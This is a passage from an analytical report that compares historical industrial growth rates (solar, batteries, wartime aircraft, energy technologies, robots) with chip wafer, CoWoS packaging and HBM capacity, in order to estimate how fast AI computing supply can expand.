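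Grid storage grew faster from a much smaller base. China had about 18 GWh installed at the end of 2022, 67 GWh a year later and 351 GWh at the end of 2025, according to two IEA PVPS reports, which is growth of 2.7x a year for three years. Annual additions, a better guide to production, were about 13.5 GWh in 2022, 48.7 GWh in 2023 and 284 GWh in the next two years combined. If additions grew at a steady rate after 2023, they roughly doubled each year. Nearly all of this storage used lithium-ion cells, but it took only a small part of Chinese cell production, so cell factories as a whole grew more slowly.

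Battery makers faced a raw-material shortage much like the one in polysilicon. Chinese lithium prices rose about tenfold between early 2021 and late 2022, then lost most of that gain in 2023 as new mines and refineries opened. According to IEA PVPS, the long decline in storage costs paused briefly in 2022.

### Solar plants and chip fabs

The growth of solar manufacturing from 2019 to 2023 is the strongest evidence so far that a large industry can expand its capacity 1.5x a year for several years. If leading-edge wafer capacity grew that fast, AI computing power would grow 2.0x a year, on the same assumptions as in the aircraft and display estimates. But chipmakers would find 1.5x much harder to reach than solar firms did.

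Chip fabs cost far more than solar factories. TCL Solar's conversion of 20 GW of cell capacity and 25 GW of module capacity will cost 2.6 billion yuan, or about $370 million. At that price, refitting enough lines to produce the world's 2025 cell output would cost about $14 billion. TSMC has put the cost of its first three fabs in Arizona at more than $65 billion. New solar plants cost more than conversions, and Arizona is an expensive place to build, but adjusting for both would not close the gap. Mid-sized Chinese companies could afford to enter the solar industry, and hundreds did, but only a few companies in the world can pay for a leading-edge fab.

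Fabs also take longer to build, at two to four years or more, compared with about one year for a solar cell plant. Solar firms could therefore respond to high prices within a year, while chipmakers must guess demand several years ahead. Fast building also led to overcapacity in solar, as hundreds of firms reacted to the same prices at once and together built twice what the market needed. TSMC has more reason to be cautious, because it would have to bear the cost of empty fabs itself.

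Solar factories can tolerate defects that would ruin a chip. A small flaw in a cell usually reduces its power slightly, and the maker can sell the panel at a lower rating, whereas a flaw in the wrong place can make a processor die useless. Solar firms even expanded with failure rates that would have left a chipmaker with very little to sell. More than half of the modules that Chinese laboratories tested for reliability in 2007 failed, during the fastest growth on record, and 14% still failed in 2011.

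Equipment is probably the largest difference between solar and AI chip manufacturing. Solar firms could choose among many toolmakers, and within a few years Chinese companies were making almost every machine on the production line. Even polysilicon, the closest thing solar had to a bottleneck, came from 22 producers in China alone in 2023, and its shortages ended once enough firms had built plants. New firms can't relieve a shortage of EUV machines this way, because only ASML knows how to make them.

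## Global chip wafer capacity over five decades

The area of silicon used by the chip industry as a whole rose about 32-fold between 1975 and 2025, an average of 1.07x a year, and growth has slowed in every decade since the 1970s. Solar manufacturers, by comparison, expanded capacity 1.5x a year for four years.

No organisation has counted fab capacity for all five decades. The longest record is of the total area of silicon wafers shipped to chipmakers. Chipmakers buy wafers to process them, so shipments follow output more closely than they follow capacity. Shipments also swing more because chipmakers build up and run down stocks.

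The figures up to 2000 come from *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (Hutcheson, 2006), a set of charts from the market research firm VLSI Research. Later figures come from SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials makers. Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002) gives SEMI's figures for 2000 and 2001.

### Converting to a common unit

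Hutcheson gives area in square centimetres and SEMI in square inches. Both convert easily into 300 mm (12-inch) wafers:

area of a 300 mm wafer = π × (15 cm)² = 707 cm² = 109.6 square inches

wafers a month = area shipped in the year ÷ area of one wafer ÷ 12

Chipmakers received 960 million cm² of silicon in 1970, equal to about 113,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. In 2025 they received 12,973 million square inches (SEMI 2026), or about 9.9 million wafers a month.

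Hutcheson's area for 2000 is 21% below SEMI's, though the gap is only 5% for 2001. Each growth rate below therefore uses only one of the two series. Combining Hutcheson's 1990 figure with SEMI's for 2000 would raise the estimate of growth in the 1990s from 1.07x to 1.10x a year.

| Period | Silicon shipped (million 300 mm wafers a month) | Annual multiplier, silicon | Annual multiplier, transistors |
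|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 0.11 to 0.65 | 1.19x | 1.51x |
| 1980–1990 | 0.65 to 1.63 | 1.10x | 1.44x |
| 1990–2000 | 1.63 to 3.35 | 1.07x | 1.64x |
| 2000–2010 | 4.26 to 7.13 | 1.05x | – |
| 2010–2020 | 7.13 to 9.44 | 1.03x | – |
| 2020–2026 (forecast) | 9.44 to 10.97 | 1.03x | – |

The 2026 figure is SEMI's October forecast of 14.42 billion square inches, reported in Chinese in DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%* (2026). It looks attainable because 10.6 billion square inches shipped in the first three quarters.

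Growth was much faster in the 1960s, at 1.7x a year, but the base was tiny. All the silicon shipped in 1960 would make about 7,000 modern wafers, less than a week's output for a fab that processes 40,000 a month.

### Transistors grew much faster than silicon

Between 1970 and 2000, the number of transistors shipped each year rose about 320,000-fold, or 1.53x a year, while silicon area rose 30-fold, or 1.12x a year. The difference came from density, as each square centimetre of silicon carried about 11,000 times as many working transistors in 2000 as in 1970, a gain of 1.36x a year. This gain includes better yields, because Hutcheson divided working transistors by all the silicon used, including faulty chips.

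So, measured in doublings, improvements in density and yield account for almost three-quarters of the growth in transistor output, and larger factory output accounts for the rest. Transistor output doubled about every 20 months, and silicon area about every six years. The density gain is also very close to the 1.35x annual growth that Dean assumed for AI chip performance per unit of silicon.

### The fastest periods

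| Window | Silicon shipped (million 300 mm wafers a month) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest three years since 1970: 1971–74 | 0.12 to 0.24 | 1.26x |
| Fastest three years since 1980: 1981–84 | 0.60 to 1.11 | 1.23x |
| Fastest three years since 2007: 2009–12 | 5.10 to 6.87 | 1.10x |
| Fastest five years since 1970: 1971–76 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 1.24x |
| Fastest five years since 1980: 1985–90 | 0.78 to 1.63 | 1.16x |
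| Fastest five years since 2007: 2009–14 | 5.10 to 7.68 | 1.09x |

Shipments have grown fastest since 1970 in 1984, when they rose 53% during the boom in Japanese memory chips. They fell 30% the next year. The fastest growth since 2000 was 40% in 2010, but about half of that increase only made up for the 18% fall SEMI recorded for 2009.

Most of the periods of fast growth start in a slump, and growth in those periods mostly reflects how quickly chipmakers can refill idle fabs. The growth rate depends heavily on which year the period starts. Starting from 2008 instead of 2009 lowers the three-year rate from 1.10x to 1.04x.

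### Direct counts of capacity

For some years there are also figures for capacity itself. A statistics programme called SICAS (Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics) collected them from chipmakers, in 200 mm wafers a week. The conversion, with 2.25 again as the ratio of the two wafers' areas, is

300 mm wafers a month = 200 mm wafers a week × (52 ÷ 12) ÷ 2.25

In the second quarter of 2006, the world's chip fabs could start 1.74 million 200 mm wafers a week, about 14% more than a year earlier, as Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported. By the fourth quarter of 2007, capacity had reached 2.12 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008). In 300 mm equivalents, capacity grew from about 2.9 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2005 to 4.1 million in the fourth quarter of 2007, or 1.14x a year. Those two and a half years are slightly too short to count as sustained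 growth, but an already large industry did expand its plant, and fabs stayed about 90% full throughout.

The financial crisis ended this growth. At the end of 2010, capacity was 4% lower than three years earlier, according to figures in Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS 4Q10 data* (2011). The SICAS reports ended after the fourth quarter of 2011. *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* quotes two companies that no longer saw any value in taking part.

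IC Insights, a market research firm that kept its own count, found that world capacity grew between 4.0% and 8.5% a year from 2016 to 2021 and forecast 8.7% growth for 2022, according to a summary in Semiconductor Digest (2022). The summary lists only two years in which capacity had shrunk, 2002 and 2009.

### What the industry expects

Forecasters expect the slow average growth to continue, with faster growth at the leading edge. SEMI (2025) projected in June 2025 that 300 mm capacity would grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, which implies a starting point of about 8.5 million. It projected that capacity at 7 nanometres and below, about a tenth of the total, would grow about 69%, from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. SEMI's more recent forecasts are in its *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) and *World Fab Forecast* (2026), both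 third-quarter editions.

| Date of forecast | Fabs covered | Years | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | All 300 mm | 2024–28 | 1.07x |
| June 2025 | 7 nm and below | 2024–28 | 1.14x |
| June 2025 | 2 nm and below | 2025–28 | over 1.35x |
| Third quarter 2026 | All 300 mm | 2026 | 1.07x |
| Third quarter 2026 | All 300 mm | 2027–29 | about 1.08x |
| Third quarter 2026 | All wafer sizes | 2026 | 1.05x |
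| Third quarter 2026 | All wafer sizes | 2027 | 1.06x |

The 2-nanometre rate is high partly because it starts from fewer than 200,000 wafers a month.

TechInsights' *Manufacturing Database* covers 14 large companies and forecasts that their capacity will be 38% higher in 2030 than in 2024, which is growth of 1.06x a year. It forecasts that their production will grow 71%, or 1.09x a year, because they will use more of their capacity. For production to grow that much more than capacity, the companies must have been using at most 81% of their capacity in 2024, the second year of the AI boom.

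Even if wafer capacity grew 1.14x a year, the rate SEMI expects for advanced processes, AI computing power would grow only about 1.5x a year under the same assumptions as the earlier cases.

### Have forecasts risen during the AI boom?

In October 2025, SEMI expected chipmakers to spend $374 billion on 300 mm equipment from 2026 to 2028. The growth rates in its third-quarter 2026 forecast imply about $515 billion for the same three years, 38% more. Between the two forecasts, the number of fabs and production lines that SEMI tracks rose from 391 to 424.

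Capacity forecasts have changed little since a few months after ChatGPT came out. In March 2023, SEMI (2023) forecast 9.6 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026, and the June 2025 projection implies 9.7 million for that year. Applying the newest growth rates to the June 2025 starting point gives about 11.3 million in 2028, compared with the earlier forecast of 11.1 million. A 38% rise in planned spending has therefore added about 2% to expected capacity.

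Several things could explain the gap. Machines bought in 2028 will mostly add output in later years. Newer processes need more equipment per wafer, and in the June 2025 outlook spending on advanced equipment rose 94% while advanced capacity rose 69%. Some of the money also upgrades existing lines without adding wafers, most clearly in memory. SEMI (2026) expected memory makers to spend $52 billion on 300 mm equipment in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, yet their capacity grows only from 4.1 million to 4.2 million wafers a month. They get more bits from each wafer, as the Korean firms did in 1992.

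Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports SEMI's count of 13 new 300 mm fabs or lines starting up in 2026 and 23 in 2027. It also reports that construction spending rises 23% in 2026 and 33% in 2027.

### Why a slow average is not a ceiling

For most of these fifty years, demand for wafers rose much more slowly than demand for computing, because denser chips supplied most of the many additional transistors customers wanted each year. Chipmakers were not trying and failing to expand faster during that time, so the growth rate of 1.07x a year is not an upper bound.

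Chipmakers also spent several years cutting back. Silicon shipments fell 29% in 2001. IC Insights attributes the 6% fall in capacity in 2009 to companies cutting capital spending by 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009, and closing many older lines. After 2021, chipmakers were adding record amounts of capacity, but silicon shipments then fell, and in 2024 they were 13% below their 2021 level. Growth averages that include such years reflect demand as much as the ability to build.

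Years when fabs were nearly full are better evidence of how fast capacity can grow. Capacity grew 12% to 16% a year in 2006 and 2007, when fabs were about 90% full, and 8.5% in 2021, when they were 93.8% full. These rates are minimums for how fast the industry could grow at its size in those years, because there is no evidence in the record that chipmakers were building as fast as they physically could.

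### Telling weak demand from a supply limit

Slow growth looks the same in a capacity series whatever caused it, so other evidence has to separate the causes.

| Evidence | Weak demand | Supply limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use | Falls, or stays low | Close to the maximum for many quarters |
| Chip prices | Fall | Rise, even for old designs |
| Orders for chipmaking machines | Fall | Exceed what toolmakers can deliver |
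| Capacity after several years of high spending | Grows faster | Still grows slowly |

In late 2011 the first row pointed to weak demand, as capacity utilization had fallen to 86.2% from 92.9% a year before. In 2010, by contrast, fabs were more than 95% full by the second quarter, according to the consultancy Semiconductor Intelligence (2010), which expected new machines to add little capacity until 2011. Output was limited that year, but only by the time it takes to install equipment. Equipment shipments were still 25% below their 2007 peak, so toolmakers could produce more.

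A limit of that kind determines how soon growth can start, but it is much weaker evidence about the rate chipmakers could sustain for five years. A third possibility is that demand is strong and machines are available, but chipmakers choose not to build because they fear the next slump. Fabs would be full and prices would rise in that case too, but toolmakers would have spare capacity.

Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests a supply shortage. The world spent $172.6 billion on chips in September 2026, almost 2.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) reports that silicon shipments in the third quarter were only 13.4% higher. Part of the difference comes from a shift towards AI chips, which sell for far more per wafer,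 but such a large gap is hard to explain without sharply higher prices. Chipmakers are responding by buying more equipment, with billings up 45% over the same year, according to SEMI (2026).

Raw silicon does not seem to be scarce, or at least wasn't in 2025. Wafer makers shipped 5.8% more area that year, but their revenue fell 1.2%, so the price per square inch fell by more than 6%. In 2017, when wafers were getting scarcer, area rose 10% and revenue rose 21%, according to SEMI's *Revenues Improve but Remain Well Below 2007 Peak* (2018).

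World totals can also show slow growth and spare capacity even if every 3-nanometre line is full, because they combine fabs facing very different demand. In 2024, makers of the most advanced chips and memory were busy with AI orders while most other chipmakers were still working through excess stock.

Data from 2027 to 2029, after the fabs now under construction have opened, will better test whether supply limits capacity growth. If prices stay high, fabs stay full and spending keeps rising, yet 300 mm capacity still grows only 1.08x a year, a supply limit will be the much more likely explanation. SEMI forecasts that equipment spending will fall 6% in 2030, as one would expect if chipmakers had caught up with demand or become less confident in it.

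## Why growth rates fall as industries get larger

Silicon shipments grew 1.19x a year in the 1970s and 1.03x a year in the 2010s, and growth in American aircraft output slowed every year from 1941 to 1944. Solar is a partial exception, because its capacity grew faster after 2019 than in the eight years before. Studies across many technologies and countries help show how regular the slowdown is and what causes it. Most are about energy, where the records are long and governments want to know how fast low-carbon technologies can spread.

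### Exponential and logistic growth

An industry that grows by the same percentage every year is growing exponentially:

X(t) = X₀ × e^(kt)

Here X₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years and k is the growth constant. The annual multiplier is e^k, so a k of 0.69 means 2x a year. Because k is constant, the growth rate never falls in this formula.

Researchers who want to allow for a limit usually use the logistic formula, which gives an S-shaped curve:

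X(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and t₀ is the moment when the industry reaches half of it. The growth rate at any moment is then

growth rate = k × (1 − X/L)

While X is tiny compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling the growth rate is half of k, and at 90% of the ceiling it is a tenth of k. The table compares two industries that start at 10 units and almost double in the first year, one of which grows logistically with a ceiling of 1,000.

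| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic: units added that year | Logistic: annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 19 | 1.96x |
| 4 | 160 | 139 | 64 | 1.86x |
| 6 | 640 | 393 | 148 | 1.61x |
| 8 | 2,560 | 721 | 157 | 1.28x |
| 10 | 10,240 | 912 | 74 | 1.09x |

The two industries are almost the same size after two years, so early data cannot show which curve an industry is on. The logistic industry's growth multiplier falls from the start, even while it adds more units each year than the year before.

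### The same addition to a small and a large base

The logistic formula describes a market that fills up. Growth rates can also fall when customers want far more than factories can make. For example, if toolmakers can equip new fabs for at most 20,000 more wafers a month each year, the percentage growth rate falls because the same increase is added to a larger base.

| Capacity at start of year (wafers a month) | Capacity at end of year | Annual multiplier |
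|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 2x |
| 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.2x |
| 500,000 | 520,000 | 1.04x |

An industry that starts with 20,000 units of capacity and adds a constant 20,000 every year grows by an average of 1.43x per year over the first five years and 1.13x per year over the next five.

An industry can keep growing at a constant rate only if its suppliers grow as fast as it does. If capacity grows 1.5x a year, toolmakers have to deliver 1.5x as many machines each year. This is risky for toolmakers because their orders can fall even while the industry is still growing. If an industry grows from 100 units to 150 and then to 180, it expands 1.2x in the second year, but its orders for new machines fall 40%, from 50 units' worth to 30.

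### Past energy technologies

*Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) summarises a pattern that Kramer and Haigh (2009) proposed for new energy technologies. In this pattern, a technology grows about 26% a year for two decades, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. It then grows by a similar amount each year until it settles at its final market share. Growth of 26% a year is tenfold in a decade and 100-fold in two. If yearly additions then stayed constant, the growth rate would fall to about 7% within ten years.

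Wilson and colleagues also cite Höök and colleagues (2012), who found that growth rates for coal, oil, gas, nuclear, biomass and hydropower were inversely proportional to output. An exact inverse relationship would also mean linear growth, because an industry with twice the output would grow at half the rate and so add the same amount each year.

Solar power's growth has not become linear so far. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), world solar generation grew from 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, or 1.27x a year. Solar supplied about 8.8% of the world's electricity in 2025. Electricity is roughly a fifth of the energy people use, so solar probably passed Kramer and Haigh's 1% threshold in 2022 or 2023. The annual increase in generation kept growing after that, from about 400 TWh in both 2023 and 2024 to 636 TWh in 2025. Generation grew 30% in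 2025, the fastest rate in eight years.

Generation comes from all the panels installed so far, though, so it keeps rising as long as anyone installs more. Solar factories made slightly fewer modules in 2025 than in 2024. If installations level off, generation will start to grow by similar amounts each year, and Kramer and Haigh will have been wrong by only a few years.

Wilson and colleagues measured how long technologies took to reach full size. They fitted logistic curves to eight: oil refineries, coal, gas and nuclear power, Danish wind turbines, Boeing's passenger jets, American cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs. Each series gives the total capacity ever built, in megawatts, in the region where the technology first spread. The ceiling L measures how far a technology grew. To allow for the growth of the energy system, they divided L by total energy use at the curve's midpoint.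 The duration is the time the technology took to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which follows from the logistic formula:

duration = ln 81 / k ≈ 4.4 / k

Technologies that grew larger took longer to get there, and a fitted line explains 84% of the variation. On that line, a technology that grew for 20 more years reached a final size about 20 times larger. A technology that took 20 years must have initially grown about 1.25x a year, and one that took 40 years about 1.12x. Worldwide, growth took from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 years for cars.

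Eight data points are very few, and the way the technologies were chosen partly produces the result. Wilson and colleagues left out technologies that were still growing exponentially, including solar, because they could not fit a reliable ceiling. So every technology in the sample had already slowed down. The study also doesn't separate technologies that hit a limit from those that people stopped wanting more of.

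### Wind and solar, country by country

In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) looked for the fastest growth that individual countries had achieved. They studied the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity, and fitted S-curves to wind and solar in the countries where growth was already steady. Growth had stopped accelerating in most of those countries. At peak growth, onshore wind typically added 0.8% of a country's total electricity supply each year (the middle half of countries ranged from 0.6% to 1.1%), and solar added 0.6% (0.4% to 0.9%).

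These percentages are additions as a share of a country's total electricity. If a country gets 2% of its electricity from wind and adds 0.8 percentage points, its wind power grows 1.4x. If it already gets 20% from wind, the same addition grows its wind power 1.04x.

Wind and solar power grew fastest in small countries. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, a Breakthrough Institute article in which Cherp and colleagues summarize their research, gives peaks of 2.6% a year for wind in Ireland and 1.8% for solar in Chile, while large countries rarely got above 1.5% for wind (Britain) or 1.1% for solar (Japan). Countries that adopted the technologies later did not expand them faster, although they could learn from the pioneers. Cherp and colleagues suggest that the conditions that delayed these countries, such as weaker institutions, also slowed their growth once they began.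 They conclude that it might be hard for the whole world to match the fastest countries.

Ember's figures imply that solar's share of world electricity rose by about 1.8 percentage points in 2025, matching Chile's peak rate. Cherp and colleagues had treated a slowdown in each country as a sign that its growth rate had peaked, but some of those slowdowns were temporary.

Three of the same researchers took this into account in a 2026 study, *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues). They found that growth in many countries comes in several pulses, often after a change of policy. In China, Australia and the Netherlands, growth was faster after the first pulse than during it. Worldwide, they could identify a peak in yearly additions for onshore wind but not for solar.

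To forecast growth, they simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, with different starting dates and one or two pulses of growth per country. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict each world's path from its countries' early years. To test the model, they gave it real data up to 2015 and compared its forecasts for 2023 with those from simple curves fitted to the same world totals.

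| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Their model (median) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

For solar, the exponential forecast was more than twice the actual figure, and the logistic forecast was less than a third of it. The logistic curve does badly because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, so the fitted ceiling moves with each new year of data. A logistic curve fitted to a few years of AI chip production would have the same problem.

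The new model's forecast may already be too low for solar as well. Its median forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of world electricity in 2030, which would require its share to grow by only 0.7 percentage points a year from the 2025 level. If the share kept growing at its 2025 pace, it would reach about 18% in 2030, close to the model's 95th percentile.

### Ordinary and emergency growth in green hydrogen

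Manufacturers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolysers. The world had only about 0.6 GW of them in 2021. Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, asked how much it could have by 2050. They used the logistic formula in yearly steps:

next year's capacity = C + b × C × (1 − C/Cmax)

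C is this year's capacity and b is the early annual growth rate. The ceiling, Cmax, rises over time as governments and buyers ask for more hydrogen. The study ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the starting capacity and b at random from plausible ranges. It then repeated this with growth rates from emergencies and other exceptional cases.

| | Ordinary growth | Emergency growth |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases behind the growth rates | Wind and solar power, 1995–2010 | 11 cases, including US wartime aircraft and ships, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones |
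| Mean early growth, worldwide | 1.39x a year | 2.26x a year |
| Chance that the EU has 100 GW in 2030 | 0.2% | 49% |
| Median year of fastest building, worldwide | About 2045 | Before 2035 |
| Share of the world's final energy in 2040 (middle half of runs) | 0.7–3.3% | 6.6–7.8% |

The emergency mean is probably too high as a guide to factories. Only American wartime production exceeded 2x a year, and it pulls up the average. Most of the 11 series also measure cumulative totals, which grow much faster than yearly production when they start near zero.

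Hydrogen did not keep up with even the ordinary case. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt) tracked 190 projects scheduled for 2023. Developers had announced 4.3 GW of new capacity for that year but finished only 0.3 GW, or 7%, on time. About 0.92 GW was running worldwide, below the 2022 model's minimum of 1.02 GW and far below its average of 3.49 GW. Growing at 1.39x a year, capacity would take about four years to reach that average.

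The delays came mainly from high costs, late subsidies, and a shortage of buyers willing to commit to expensive hydrogen. None of the projects that lacked a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on time in 2023. The accuracy of the starting figure therefore mattered more than the choice of historical growth rate, and announced chip factories need the same check.

### Robots in 2025

Denain and Rivière's estimates of current output and growth for five kinds of robot show how much growth rates can differ at a single moment. The last two columns are calculated from their doubling times, which are based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

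| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Annual multiplier | Units added in 2025, on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x | 12,000 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x | 46,000 |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09x | 46,000 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29x | 3.6 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22x | 5.9 million |

Output of humanoid robots is growing 4x a year and output of robot arms 1.09x, but makers of robot arms added almost four times as many units. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid rate anomalous because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think even 5 to 10 million by the end of 2030 would require a large jump in demand, followed by aggressive expansion by parts suppliers.

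The number of units produced doesn't explain all the growth rates in the table. Drone makers produce 28 times as many units as robot-arm makers, yet their output is growing faster. Robot arms are an old product, and factories were already buying close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. But sales growth sped up again in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded, much as national solar growth did in its later pulses.

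### What to measure size against

Units are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to whether an industry is large enough for its size to limit its growth. Making ten thousand bombers takes a huge industry, while ten thousand solar panels are a single delivery. The growth rate also depends on how the industry is defined. Solar generation grew 30% in 2025, but wind and solar together grew 18%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

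An industry's share of its final market shows how much room is left for new customers. Adjusting for market size can also reverse a conclusion about whether growth is unprecedented. Van Sluisveld, Harmsen and colleagues found in *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2°C scenarios* that growth in climate scenarios reaches unprecedented levels in absolute terms, but mostly stays within the historical range after adjusting for growth in the whole system. Wilson and colleagues even found that growth in some scenarios was slower than in the past. Nuclear power took more than 85 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in the scenarios, compared with 19 years historically.

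Market share is less useful for predicting growth in AI computing because nobody knows the ceiling on demand. Solar power cannot exceed 100% of all electricity, but cheaper computing may keep creating new uses. A logistic slowdown caused by saturated demand could be many years away, but a shortage of machines or parts could slow factory growth much sooner.

For a question about factories, an industry's size is best compared with the plant, tools and workers it could draw in from elsewhere. Each humanoid robot, for example, needs about six planetary reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and humanoids used roughly 3% of them in 2025. Robot makers can grow quickly by taking a larger share, but at 500,000 humanoids a year they would need all 3 million. After that, they could grow only as fast as reducer production.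 If humanoid output grew 4x a year, it would reach 500,000 in two and a half years.

AI chips are much further along, because their designers already buy most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging. Few similar lines are left to take over, so growth in those two inputs depends on building new lines. More AI chips can still be made on leading-edge wafer lines that now make phone chips.

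### Large industries that kept growing fast

Aircraft and solar panels are the strongest evidence against a simple rule that size slows growth. American output of military planes grew 2.5x in 1942, from more than 19,000, and growth in solar capacity sped up again after 2019.

The aircraft and solar industries produced many units but were small compared with the resources available to them. Aircraft plants could draw on a huge car industry and a large pool of workers, and their growth was slowing by 1943, when managers were scarce. Solar firms could buy cheap production lines from many toolmakers, and their expansion ended for lack of buyers, well before they ran out of machines or workers.

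Size therefore slows growth mainly when an industry has used up the resources it can draw from other industries, or has met its customers' demand. Until then, a large industry can speed up again if demand jumps. Statistical studies reach very different results for the same technology because formulas based only on past size leave out how many of those resources remain.

### A rule for comparing cases

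A past growth rate doesn't carry over to a new industry if it would require suppliers to increase their deliveries by much more than suppliers did in the past case. Converting the rate into the amount suppliers would have to deliver each year, and comparing that with what they deliver now, shows the size of the required increase.

In June 2025, SEMI projected that capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, which means adding about 140,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. Growing at solar's rate of 1.5x a year would add 425,000 in the first year, three times as much, and almost 640,000 in the second. Solar is therefore a useful precedent for advanced chips only if toolmakers can triple their deliveries for these lines at once and then raise them by half every year.

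## AI chip inputs since 2022: packaging, stacked memory and leading-edge wafers

Since late 2022, AI chip designers have been ordering more CoWoS packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and leading-edge wafers. Each chip needs all three, but suppliers have expanded them at different rates. During 2025, TSMC's CoWoS capacity and worldwide sales of HBM each grew about 1.9x, while TSMC's shipments of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers grew 1.3x.

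### CoWoS packaging

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and firms in its supply chain. Epoch AI compiled the figures up to 2025 as year-end ranges, and the multipliers use their midpoints. The later figures come from a July 2026 report in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, as summarised in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Added in the year | Annual multiplier |
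|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 23,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 32,500 | 1.9x |
| 2026 (expected) | 130,000 | 60,000 | 1.9x |
| 2027 (target) | 200,000 | 70,000 | 1.5x |
| 2027 (optimistic) | 240,000–260,000 | 120,000 | 1.9x |

Capacity grew 2.2x to 3.1x in 2024 and 1.6x to 2.1x in 2025, so growth slowed even allowing for the uncertainty in these estimates. The evidence of a slowdown since then is weaker. TSMC had planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but is now heading for 130,000, and suppliers regard the 2027 target as a minimum. Capacity would then have grown about 2.1x a year over three years, from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023.

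Other estimates give different rates. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho expects 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at 260,000 only by 2028, which would mean growth of 1.4x a year after 2026. TSMC says CoWoS capacity grows 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which is consistent with the 200,000 target if capacity in 2022 was about 10,600. In that case, capacity grew only about 1.4x in 2023, so growth sped up before it slowed.

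Packaging plants are quick to equip. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for the machines. Contractors are working around the clock on almost all of TSMC's new plants. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AP8, the former Innolux display factory, should exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, or about 30% of all CoWoS capacity.

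The series leaves out packaging by other firms. Nvidia used the American firm Amkor to package some chips for China, and Google and Amazon have begun using Intel's competing process, EMIB. But wafer counts overstate growth in the number of finished chips, because packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of a reticle (the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure) and is developing versions of nine and fourteen reticles. A wafer would hold about a third as many fourteen-reticle packages as five-reticle ones.

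Packaging has limited AI chip production on and off. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025 as new lines opened. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues still judged that the shortage was easing, because TSMC had no motive to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said packaging supply was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He welcomed Intel's packaging as a way to meet some of the demand.

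### High-bandwidth memory

Revenue is the clearest record of HBM's growth. Epoch AI bases its series on Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It estimates that quarterly sales rose 4.5-fold in seven quarters, from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025, with one dip at the start of 2025. Two years of data is too little to show sustained growth, and part of the increase may come from a shift to newer, more expensive generations.

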